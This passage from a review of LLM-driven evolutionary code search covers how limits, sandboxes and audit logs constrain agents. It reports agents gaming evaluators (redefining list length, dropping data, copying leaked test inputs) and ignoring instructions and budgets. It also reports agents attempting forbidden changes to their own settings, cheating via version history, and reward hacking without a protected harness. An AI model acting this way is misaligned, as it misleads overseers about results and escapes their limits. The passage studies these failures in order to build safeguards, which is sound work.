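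To test the argument from *The Bitter Lesson*, researchers would have to repeat all of this with weaker and stronger models and several budgets. Farahbakhsh and colleagues haven't varied the model on a fixed task. Examining the winning programs would also help. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that a better score can come from a new algorithm or from re-tuning an old one. If an agent wins mainly by re-tuning, a pipeline with a step that tries several values for each number in the program might do as well on a smaller budget.

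Finally, each version would need far more runs than usual. With the variation that Smith observed, ten runs per version could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.029 would take about 45 runs per version. At $100 per run, 45 runs of each of the five versions would cost $22,500 for one task and one model.

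## What people can set before a run and change during it

A team may want a good final score and also need to be sure that the search stays within certain limits. Code can enforce a limit, for example by making a file read-only or ending a run after 24 hours. If a limit is only written in the prompt, the model may not follow it. People can also look for violations afterwards and throw out the results.

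In a fixed pipeline, the model only returns text, so the code enforces most limits through how it handles that text. An agent edits files and runs commands, so each limit needs its own safeguard.

### What AlphaEvolve's customers can set

Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* shows how much control the user of a commercial pipeline has. The main settings are:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
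| Description of the problem | Up to 5,000 characters |
| Reference material for the prompt | Google advises staying under 200,000 tokens |
| Code that the model may change | One or more marked blocks |
| Models | One or two Gemini models, and each one's share of the calls |
| Number of programs | 2 to 100,000; the default is 100 |
| Programs in progress at once | 1 to 30 |
| Running time | Up to seven days; the default is 24 hours |
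| Choice of parents | One probability, for tasks with several scores |

The customer's last setting is the probability that AlphaEvolve picks a parent from the Pareto frontier instead of using its normal selection rule. The frontier is the group of programs that no other program beats on one score without losing on another. For a task with a single score, this probability must be zero, so the customer has no say in how AlphaEvolve picks parents. A pipeline's selection rule can therefore be fixed by someone other than its user.

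Customers have full control over scoring, because the evaluator runs on their own machines. A customer's program requests candidates from Google, runs them and sends back the scores. Google Cloud advises customers to build their own safeguards, which should stop any candidate still running after 30 minutes and give it a very low score, and reject code that uses certain risky commands.

Customers can stop a run and resume it later, but the reference lists no operation for changing an existing run's settings. They can still influence the search by sending comments with each score, and AlphaEvolve passes those comments to the model. They could also correct the evaluator partway through, but starting again is usually safer, because the archive would still contain the old scores and a program that exploited the earlier version might still be picked as a parent.

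### How mathematicians found missing constraints

Before the first run, people often don't know which limits they need. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe worked this out. Over three months, they created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments on their own research problems. Each mathematician had a 45-minute introduction, could message the developers at any time, and gave an interview after three or four weeks. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, looked for patterns in the interviews, messages and experiment records.

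The term "intentmaking" refers to working out what to ask for by watching what the system does with earlier requests. One typical participant ran a series of short experiments on a single problem, changing the set-up each time, before starting any that lasted several days.

People saw the need for some constraints only after a candidate exploited their absence. One candidate used a trick that few people would think to forbid in advance. It defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant, presumably to make the evaluator miscount.

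In other cases, the score gave the search too little information. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge in a geometric problem with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. AlphaEvolve got no credit for five cuts that missed only a few edges, so the score didn't show when it was getting close to a five-cut solution. A developer suggested counting these near misses too, with a penalty for missed edges large enough that complete solutions would still score best.

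Google DeepMind had already spent nine months building an interface around problems like these, which its internal users had run into first:

- An assistant turns a plain-language description into a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator, along with code that draws each candidate.
- A test run shows the starting program's score and picture before the expensive search begins.
- A second model checks the set-up for known kinds of exploit.
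- A dashboard shows the scores over time, the family tree of programs, and pictures and summaries of candidates.

The mathematicians relied mostly on the score chart, the pictures and the mathematical objects that the programs produced. Few wanted to read the programs themselves, which could be over 1,000 lines long.

With this interface, a model drafts the evaluator and a person approves it. Some participants rarely wrote code, so they may have had to judge the draft mainly by its test results. One participant complained that the assistant sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code when asked to update a single function.

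The check for exploits caught common ones before the search started, but others still appeared during runs. The study had no comparison group without the interface, so it can't show how much any part of the interface helped. The participants also had no strict spending limits, and people who pay for each run might not be able to discover their constraints by abandoning so many runs.

### Small edits and full rewrites

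AlphaEvolve's markers work because the code that applies an edit changes nothing outside them. If a pipeline instead accepts a rewrite of the whole file, the model can also change or remove the code around the part it should improve.

Cheng and colleagues saw this happen on two tasks. In PRISM, the model-placement task, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the chips' memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In Cloudcast, a task about copying data between cloud providers, the model should have changed only the function that finds routes, but a full rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

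They therefore recommend starting with small edits and switching to full rewrites only when the search needs programs with a different structure. Small edits keep each candidate close to its parent, though a major redesign then takes several generations. Before switching to full rewrites, people should remove any code that the search doesn't need to change.

Most of the protection comes from the boundary of the editable block rather than the size of the edit. If the memory limit were inside the block, even a one-line edit could delete it. Restricting the model to edits also can't prevent exploits within the block, such as returning two samples instead of a whole signal. Cheng and colleagues observed that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and more subtle, but they give examples without reporting rates.

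### Autoresearch and its evaluation file

*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), released in March 2026 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows how few limits an agent needs to start improving the training of a small language model. The set-up has three main files. A person writes the instructions in `program.md`. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model and its training procedure. The third file, `prepare.py`, handles the data and the evaluation, and should stay as it is. In each experiment, the agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improves.

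The project's README labels the evaluation file "do not modify" but describes nothing that enforces this, such as file permissions or a later check. It also tells users to start their coding agent and "disable all permissions", which probably means turning off its requests for approval. An agent with normal access to the folder could therefore edit the code that scores its work.

The best-known run still went well. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a larger model, they made training 11% faster. This is some evidence that the improvements were real, since a trick that only exploited a flaw in the small model's evaluation would be less likely to speed up a larger model.

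Other projects with similar set-ups have added enforcement. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares AI research agents, lets them change only listed files. After each test, code checks that the protected files and the version history are intact, and reverses the step if they aren't.

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark modelled on autoresearch, uses both instructions and code to restrict agents. The prompt forbids agents from changing the evaluator, using the internet or installing software. The researchers check the records after each run and disqualify any agent that broke a rule. Code enforces the time limit. The official score comes from an original copy of the evaluator outside the agent's folder, so an agent that edited its own copy wouldn't change its official score.

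### Instructions that agents didn't follow

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) adapted autoresearch to economic forecasting. Combining many experts' forecasts usually gives better predictions than relying on one, and Shin wanted a rule for choosing two settings in a method of combining them. The agent's instructions were not to mix in other methods, but they also included a suggestion to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas.

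All three runs drifted from the assigned method. The one with the best result ended up ranking the forecasters by recent accuracy and correcting for the latest error. On later data that the search hadn't used, its typical error was 19% smaller than that of a simple average of the forecasts. The run that stayed closest to the assigned method did worst, with an error 9% larger than the simple average's. Departing from the method therefore produced better forecasts but left Shin's question unanswered.

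The budget of 200 experiments was also not strictly enforced. The runs made 232, 228 and 201, because the code that counted them could block a new session but couldn't end one already in progress. The instructions banned using future data, and Shin also enforced the ban through the evaluator, which at each date gave the forecasting program only the data from before that date.

Clearer instructions help only partly. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, gave agents a tool for changing their own settings and found that written bans worked mainly when a request used similar wording. The agents attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases, and a check built into the tool blocked every attempt. The check covers only that tool, so an agent with a command line could change the settings file directly. Search agents normally have one, so their limits have to apply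 to the files themselves.

### Sandboxes and network access

A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) tested agents on software bugs that the projects' own developers had already fixed. The correct fixes were available in the projects' version history and on the internet. With the default settings, a check found that the agent had cheated in 19 of 60 attempts, which raised its apparent success rate from 50% to 65%. When the researchers blocked access to both sources, the same check found no cheating.

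Sandboxes can also have gaps that their designers didn't expect. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), each agent could read and write only its own folder. No agent opened another run's files, but two agents listed the programs running on the machine and saw other agents' commands, which folder permissions don't hide.

Blocking the internet prevents the agent from looking up methods or manuals. Karpathy counts internet access among autoresearch's advantages over older automated methods. People can partly make up for its absence by supplying documents in advance, as AVO's designers did.

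### Spending, stopping and redirecting

A pipeline's cost is fairly predictable because each candidate takes a similar number of model calls. For Cheng and colleagues, 100 iterations cost no more than $15 to $30, depending on the task. An agent can make hundreds of calls before it submits anything, so a limit on submissions doesn't limit spending. That requires a cap on money, tokens or time, which code checks while the agent is working. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) limits how many times an agent can use its tools in each session.

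People can easily stop a run in both arrangements, as long as code outside the model can end the process. Changing a search's direction is harder with an agent than in a pipeline, where people can add a hint to the prompt and every later call will include it. Cheng and colleagues tried this on two stalled searches. On a task that balances a model's load between chips, progress had stopped after 12 iterations, and a hint about proportional allocation raised the score by 28%. On Cloudcast, a hint about sharing routes between destinations raised the score by 48%.

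Hints can also mislead the search. On transaction scheduling, a suggestion to group transactions into batches led it to worse designs. The researchers recommend giving no hints at first and adding them only after progress stalls.

An agent would also receive a hint, but would read it alongside hours of its own earlier reasoning. People can also edit the agent's stored notes. Autoloop, a tool from GitHub Next, keeps its history, lessons and priorities in plain text files for this purpose. If the agent has wrongly recorded that an approach doesn't work, a person can delete the note before the next attempt, but the agent still decides what to try.

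### Which limits survive when an agent sets the order

| Limit | Fixed pipeline | Self-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The evaluator defines it | Still holds, if the agent can't change the evaluator or its result |
| Which code can change | Code applies edits only inside the markers | Needs protected files or a check on each submission |
| Total cost | A cap on candidates roughly sets it | Needs a cap on money, tokens or time |
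| What the model reads | Code builds every prompt | Disappears, unless a sandbox hides everything else |
| Tests on every candidate | Code runs them each time | Holds for official submissions, but not for local tests |
| Variety of parents | The selection rule provides it | Disappears, unless designers rebuild it |

Variety is the easiest of these to lose without noticing. Over a long FunSearch run, each of the ten islands supplies about a tenth of the prompts, however well it is doing, but an agent that controls its own search can put every attempt into one family of programs. AgentDiscover tells its agent to change ideas when progress slows, but the agent may not follow that instruction.

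Designers can restore some of this in code. They can have a fixed rule choose the program each session starts from, as in Vesper, or give each island its own agent, as in AgenticEvolve. The server that accepts submissions could also limit how many it accepts in a row from the same category. It would have to work out the category from the candidate itself, not from the parent the agent names.

None of these measures keeps the lines of search fully separate if agents can read the whole archive. A sandbox could hide the other islands' programs, but then the agent could not combine ideas from different lines, which is one reason to use an agent.

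People can also choose varied starting programs before the run. On the table-reordering task, Cheng and colleagues started OpenEvolve's islands from programs with different structures, and the best score rose from 0.74 to 0.7755. The same approach would work with several agents, each starting from a different program, though nothing would stop them from later settling on the same idea.

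## What the records show and what an auditor can conclude

Limits on a search are more useful if someone can check afterwards that the search stayed within them. Someone auditing a finished run may want to know whether the final program is correct, how the search found it, and whether anything broke the rules.

An auditor can often check a result's correctness without any records of the search. For circle packing, a short program can confirm in exact arithmetic that 26 circles fit inside the square without overlapping, whether a pipeline or an agent placed them. A graphics kernel is harder to check because tests can cover only some of the possible inputs, but the auditor would still test the kernel rather than study the search. An independent check is safer than rerunning the search's own evaluator, which may have missed an exploit.

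An auditor needs records of the run to determine how the search found the program and whether it stayed within the rules. In AgentDiscover's load-balancing task, for example, test inputs leaked when some candidates printed them, and later candidates contained prepared answers. An auditor who read one of the later programs would probably notice the prepared answers, but would need the earlier submissions to see where they came from. A history that keeps only improvements could omit a candidate that printed the inputs, because that candidate may have scored badly.

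One logged command can prove that an agent opened a forbidden file, but to conclude that it never did, an auditor needs a log of every command and some assurance that nobody has altered the log. In a fixed pipeline, the model can't run commands, so the auditor can confirm from the pipeline's code that the model had no way to open the file. A candidate program might still have opened it while running.

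### What each system records

In a pipeline, the code around the model handles every prompt and every reply, so it can log them all in the same form. That doesn't mean it will. Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs from four pipelines (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA) and found that each logged different parts of the search. They converted everything to one format with six kinds of record:

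- the run's settings, including the model, the starting program and the budget
- the full text of every candidate
- the evaluator's raw output, including errors and timings
- the links from parents to offspring
- the exact prompt behind each candidate
- whatever someone needs to run the evaluator again.

They left out any run whose programs they couldn't rerun with the original evaluator.

The agent systems keep different records:

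| System | Which attempts | What the model read | How it records parents | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with full logging | All | Every prompt | Code logs the programs it selected | Only what the model's reply contains |
| AVO | Committed versions; the conversation history covers the rest | Conversation history | The order of the commits | Conversation history |
| CORAL | Every official attempt, including crashes and timeouts | Conversation logs | Code logs the version that the agent edited | Attempt descriptions, notes and conversation logs |
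| AgentDiscover | Every distinct program submitted | Code extracts this from the session transcript | The agent names them | Reasoning text, predictions and lessons |

AVO's agent explored more than 500 directions in its main run, and the committed history holds 40 kernels with their scores. An auditor with only this history could rerun all 40 kernels and confirm that they were correct and fast. The history doesn't show which ideas failed, how often the agent called the scoring function, or whether it tried something forbidden and then abandoned it. The agent's conversation history contains much of this, including compiler output and profiles, but Chen and colleagues describe it as the agent's memory and don't say whether they preserved a complete copy. They also don't define a "direction", so the number of measurements in each one is unclear.

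A pipeline's history can be just as selective if it keeps only the successes. GEPA accepts a new program only if it passes a first comparison. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, it rejected 1,708 of 2,137 programs, so a log of only the accepted programs would have left out 80% of them.

CORAL's code records every official attempt and saves a copy of the shared notes and skills at each evaluation. Because agents keep rewriting their notes, an auditor needs these copies to work out what a note contained when another agent read it.

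The attempt records don't cover local tests, so Qu and colleagues counted those from the agents' logs, using fixed rules and a language model that classified the agents' actions. The count is therefore an estimate.

Parent links can also miss much of the influence between agents. In a four-agent run on packing irregular shapes, only 12% of attempts started from another agent's program, but 87% of rounds referred to notes or skills written by other agents. An auditor who looked only at parent links would conclude that the agents had worked almost independently.

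### Facts and claims in AgentDiscover

When an agent names a candidate's parents and the files it used, AgentDiscover's database stores these statements as claims, because the server checks that the parents and files exist but not that the agent used them. After the session, code goes through the transcript and records which candidates the agent retrieved and which files it read. The agent can't write or change these entries, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues call facts.

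Suppose an agent submits a circle-packing program and names candidate 12, an old grid layout, as its only parent. The transcript shows that the agent also retrieved candidate 31, which uses staggered rows. If the new program uses staggered rows and shares most of its code with candidate 31, the agent's account is at least incomplete. Without the retrieval record, an auditor using the family tree would attribute the new program's improvement to the grid layout.

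| | The agent named it as a parent | The agent didn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved it | The account is plausible | The agent may have left out a source, or looked at the program and not used it |
| The agent didn't retrieve it | The claim may be false, or the program was already in the workspace | Nothing suggests a link |

A mismatch justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a claim is false. AgentDiscover's workspace still holds the last program from the previous session, so an agent can build on that program without retrieving anything from the database. A retrieval shows only that the text reached the model, which may not have used it. The auditor can compare the programs themselves, but this detects copied code better than borrowed ideas.

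The agent must also predict each candidate's score, in words and as a number, before it submits the program. It can't revise the prediction after seeing the score, so the prediction is better evidence of what the agent expected than an explanation it writes later. An agent that repeatedly predicts large gains and gets none probably doesn't understand how its changes affect the score.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues tell the agent that the platform records its retrievals separately from its claims, which may encourage accurate claims. They haven't published a comparison of the claims with the records, so we don't know how often the claims are wrong.

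### Why the number of attempts matters

When measurements are noisy, the best of many attempts will usually look better than it is. Suppose a kernel's measured speed varies randomly by 0.5% (one standard deviation), and an agent tries many changes that have no real effect. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best result will on average appear to be faster by

$$\text{apparent gain} = m_n\,\sigma,$$

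where $\sigma$ is the noise and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. For 40 draws $m_n$ is about 2.16, and for 500 it is about 3.04.

| Number of trials | Apparent gain, one timing each | Apparent gain, average of ten timings each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor who knew of only 40 of the 500 trials would allow 1.1% for luck, when the right allowance is 1.5%. A 1.3% improvement would then look real, although chance alone could easily produce it.

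This example doesn't describe AVO's actual run. Many of its 500 directions produced kernels that were wrong or clearly slower, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky measurement. But the agent may have measured some directions several times.

Repeated timing solves part of the problem. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and report the average and the spread. Averaging ten timings reduces random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, as in the last column. Timing the winner again helps even more, because any luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to a new measurement. But repetition can't remove an error that affects every timing on one machine, and small differences stay uncertain. AVO's smallest lead over cuDNN on causal attention was 0.4%, which would be hard to tell from zero with the noise in the example, even after ten timings of each kernel.

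The test on 80 configurations addresses a different kind of luck, where a kernel really is faster but only in the cases that the search measured. Only eight of the 80 counted towards the score. AVO's main kernel beat cuDNN on 68 configurations and FlashAttention-4 on 74, so even if it won all eight scored configurations, it won at least 60 and 66 of the other 72. It would have won about 36 of those against each if the kernels were equally fast and the results independent. The version for grouped-query attention did similarly well, with average gains of 7.1% over cuDNN and 2.5% over FlashAttention-4 across its own 80 tests.

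The 72 results aren't fully independent, since they all come from the same kernel. But a lucky measurement during the search couldn't produce this many wins on new cases. A good test on new cases can partly make up for an incomplete history, because the auditor then doesn't need to know exactly how many attempts came before the winner.

Tasks with exact scores, such as circle packing, have no measurement noise, so the highest-scoring of 500 valid attempts really is the best of them. The number of attempts still matters when programs are scored on a limited set of tests, because one of many programs may happen to suit those tests. It also matters when people compare the efficiency of systems whose local tests nobody counted.

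AgentDiscover's database also doesn't show repeated submissions. It identifies each candidate by its exact text, so the same program submitted five times appears as one candidate. If the evaluator is noisy, an auditor should count submissions in the session transcripts instead.

### Stated reasons and repeatable inputs

Agent logs usually contain much more information than pipeline logs about why a search took a particular turn. Some of the reasons an agent gives are about the program, and an auditor can test those. After reaching 1,181 cycles, CORAL's agent wrote a note claiming that its change saved 64 vector operations but added 512 ordinary ones, and that the chip had spare capacity for the added operations. Anyone with the programs from before and after the change can check this by counting the operations and running the simulator.

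Other reasons are about the agent's own decision, such as a note that it switched to staggered rows because the grid had stopped improving. That may be why it switched, or something else in its context may have prompted the change and the model then wrote a plausible explanation. An auditor can't tell which from the log. This problem may get worse. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

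Pipeline logs are more uniform, so people can count and compare thousands of calls without first interpreting each one. A prompt and a reply don't explain why the model wrote one program rather than another, but the log contains the complete input, so an auditor can experiment with it, which is more reliable than asking the model. For example, to find out whether an idea came from an inspiration program, the auditor can remove that program from the prompt, send the prompt many times and see how often the idea still appears.

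An agent's step is harder to repeat because its input includes the conversation so far and the state of every file it could open. AgentDiscover's restarts make repeating a step easier, because a new session doesn't carry over the old conversation. To find out what a particular lesson or note contributed, an auditor could copy a run between sessions, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues did to test guidance. Each test would require a whole session rather than a single call.

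### What search histories reveal

The 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected show how much an auditor can learn from complete records. The runs, of 100 iterations each, cover 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming and contain 10,672 different programs.

Most of the programs had no part in the final result. The chain from the starting program to the best one was typically six steps long in mathematics and four in the programming contests. An auditor who saw only that chain would correctly trace the best program's ancestry but learn almost nothing about how the search used its budget.

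The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. In one run on the Heilbronn triangle problem, the model changed a setting called the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back a few iterations later, and then repeated the cycle. Some of this is harmless, since it makes sense to restore an old value when the new one doesn't help. But the share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that the searches were increasingly repeating earlier attempts.

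Next, the researchers used a language model to sort the changes into nine types, such as tuning numbers, fixing bugs and replacing the main algorithm. When one researcher labelled 200 changes without seeing the model's answers, the two agreed on the full set of labels for about three-quarters of them.

Tuning numbers was the most common type of change, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were about 3.6 times as high for changes that added or removed an outside software library, and about 1.6 times as high for changes that made the code more efficient or replaced a main part of the algorithm. These are correlations, and only 104 changes involved a library, so the results don't show that making more changes of these types would improve a search.

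A further experiment tested how much of the final score came from tuning. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a standard tuning method try 24 settings for the numbers in each one, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. Tuning improved 22 of them. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the entire run, and 13 did at least as well. In one Heilbronn run, the evolutionary search finished at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886. If a team says that a late gain came from a new algorithm, an auditor can test the claim by tuning earlier programs from the run, but only if the log contains their full text.

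The researchers also used the histories to score old programs on new tests. For 30 runs on programming contests, they compared the starting program with the final one on the contests' private tests. In 9 of these runs, performance on the private tests fell even though the public score had risen. On one contest, ShinkaEvolve's final program lost 1,610 rating points in this way, while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606.

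Finally, they sent the saved prompts behind 36 record-setting programs to a model again, ten times each. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and they typically reached about 76% of its score. So an outsider can't regenerate a run even with a complete set of prompts, and the log must also include the model's replies.

All of these runs came from fixed pipelines, so they don't show whether agents repeat themselves as often or rely as much on tuning. An agent can look up what it has already tried, which might reduce repetition. To find out, researchers would need every version of the program that the agent tested, including those it never submitted.

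### A minimum record for an agent's run

To reconstruct an agent's run, an outsider would need at least:

- the starting conditions: the task description, starting program, evaluator, reference documents, instructions, tools, permissions, software versions, model settings and budget
- every model call, with its input, output, time and cost, including calls to supervisors, advisers and reviewers
- every command and file access, with its result
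- enough copies of the workspace and shared memory to rebuild them as they were at any submission
- every evaluator call, with the exact program, the evaluator's version, the raw output and the score, including failures and repeated submissions
- every local test, marked as local so that people can count it separately
- the agent's declared parents, predictions and reasons, stored apart from what the platform observed
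- every outside intervention, such as a reminder, a restart, a hint from a person or a correction to the evaluator.

The agent must not be able to change this record, because if it can tamper with its scores, the auditor needs a history that it couldn't also edit. CORAL keeps its attempt records in a folder that agents can reach with ordinary file tools, and Qu and colleagues describe protections for the evaluator but none for those records. In AEvo, a protected harness runs the official evaluator and records each candidate with its score, cost and origin. When Zhang and colleagues removed the harness, two of three runs on Anthropic's kernel task ended in reward hacking and produced no valid result. The harness protects both the evaluator and the records, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of protecting the records.

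Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle. A typical pipeline run in the collection used about 1.7 million tokens of prompts and half a million of replies, or roughly ten megabytes of text. An agent's calls are longer, but each one mostly repeats the earlier conversation, so the log needs to store only the new text. Large data files and copies of the workspace take more room, though the log can store each unchanged file just once.

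An auditor couldn't read all of this for a week-long run and would have to work from samples. One test is to pick a few submissions at random, rebuild the workspace as it was at each submission, and run the evaluator again. If the files or scores don't match, part of the record is missing or wrong. AgentDiscover keeps much of what this test requires, but it saves the workspace only at the end of each session, so the auditor would have to reconstruct earlier states from the transcript, one edit at a time.
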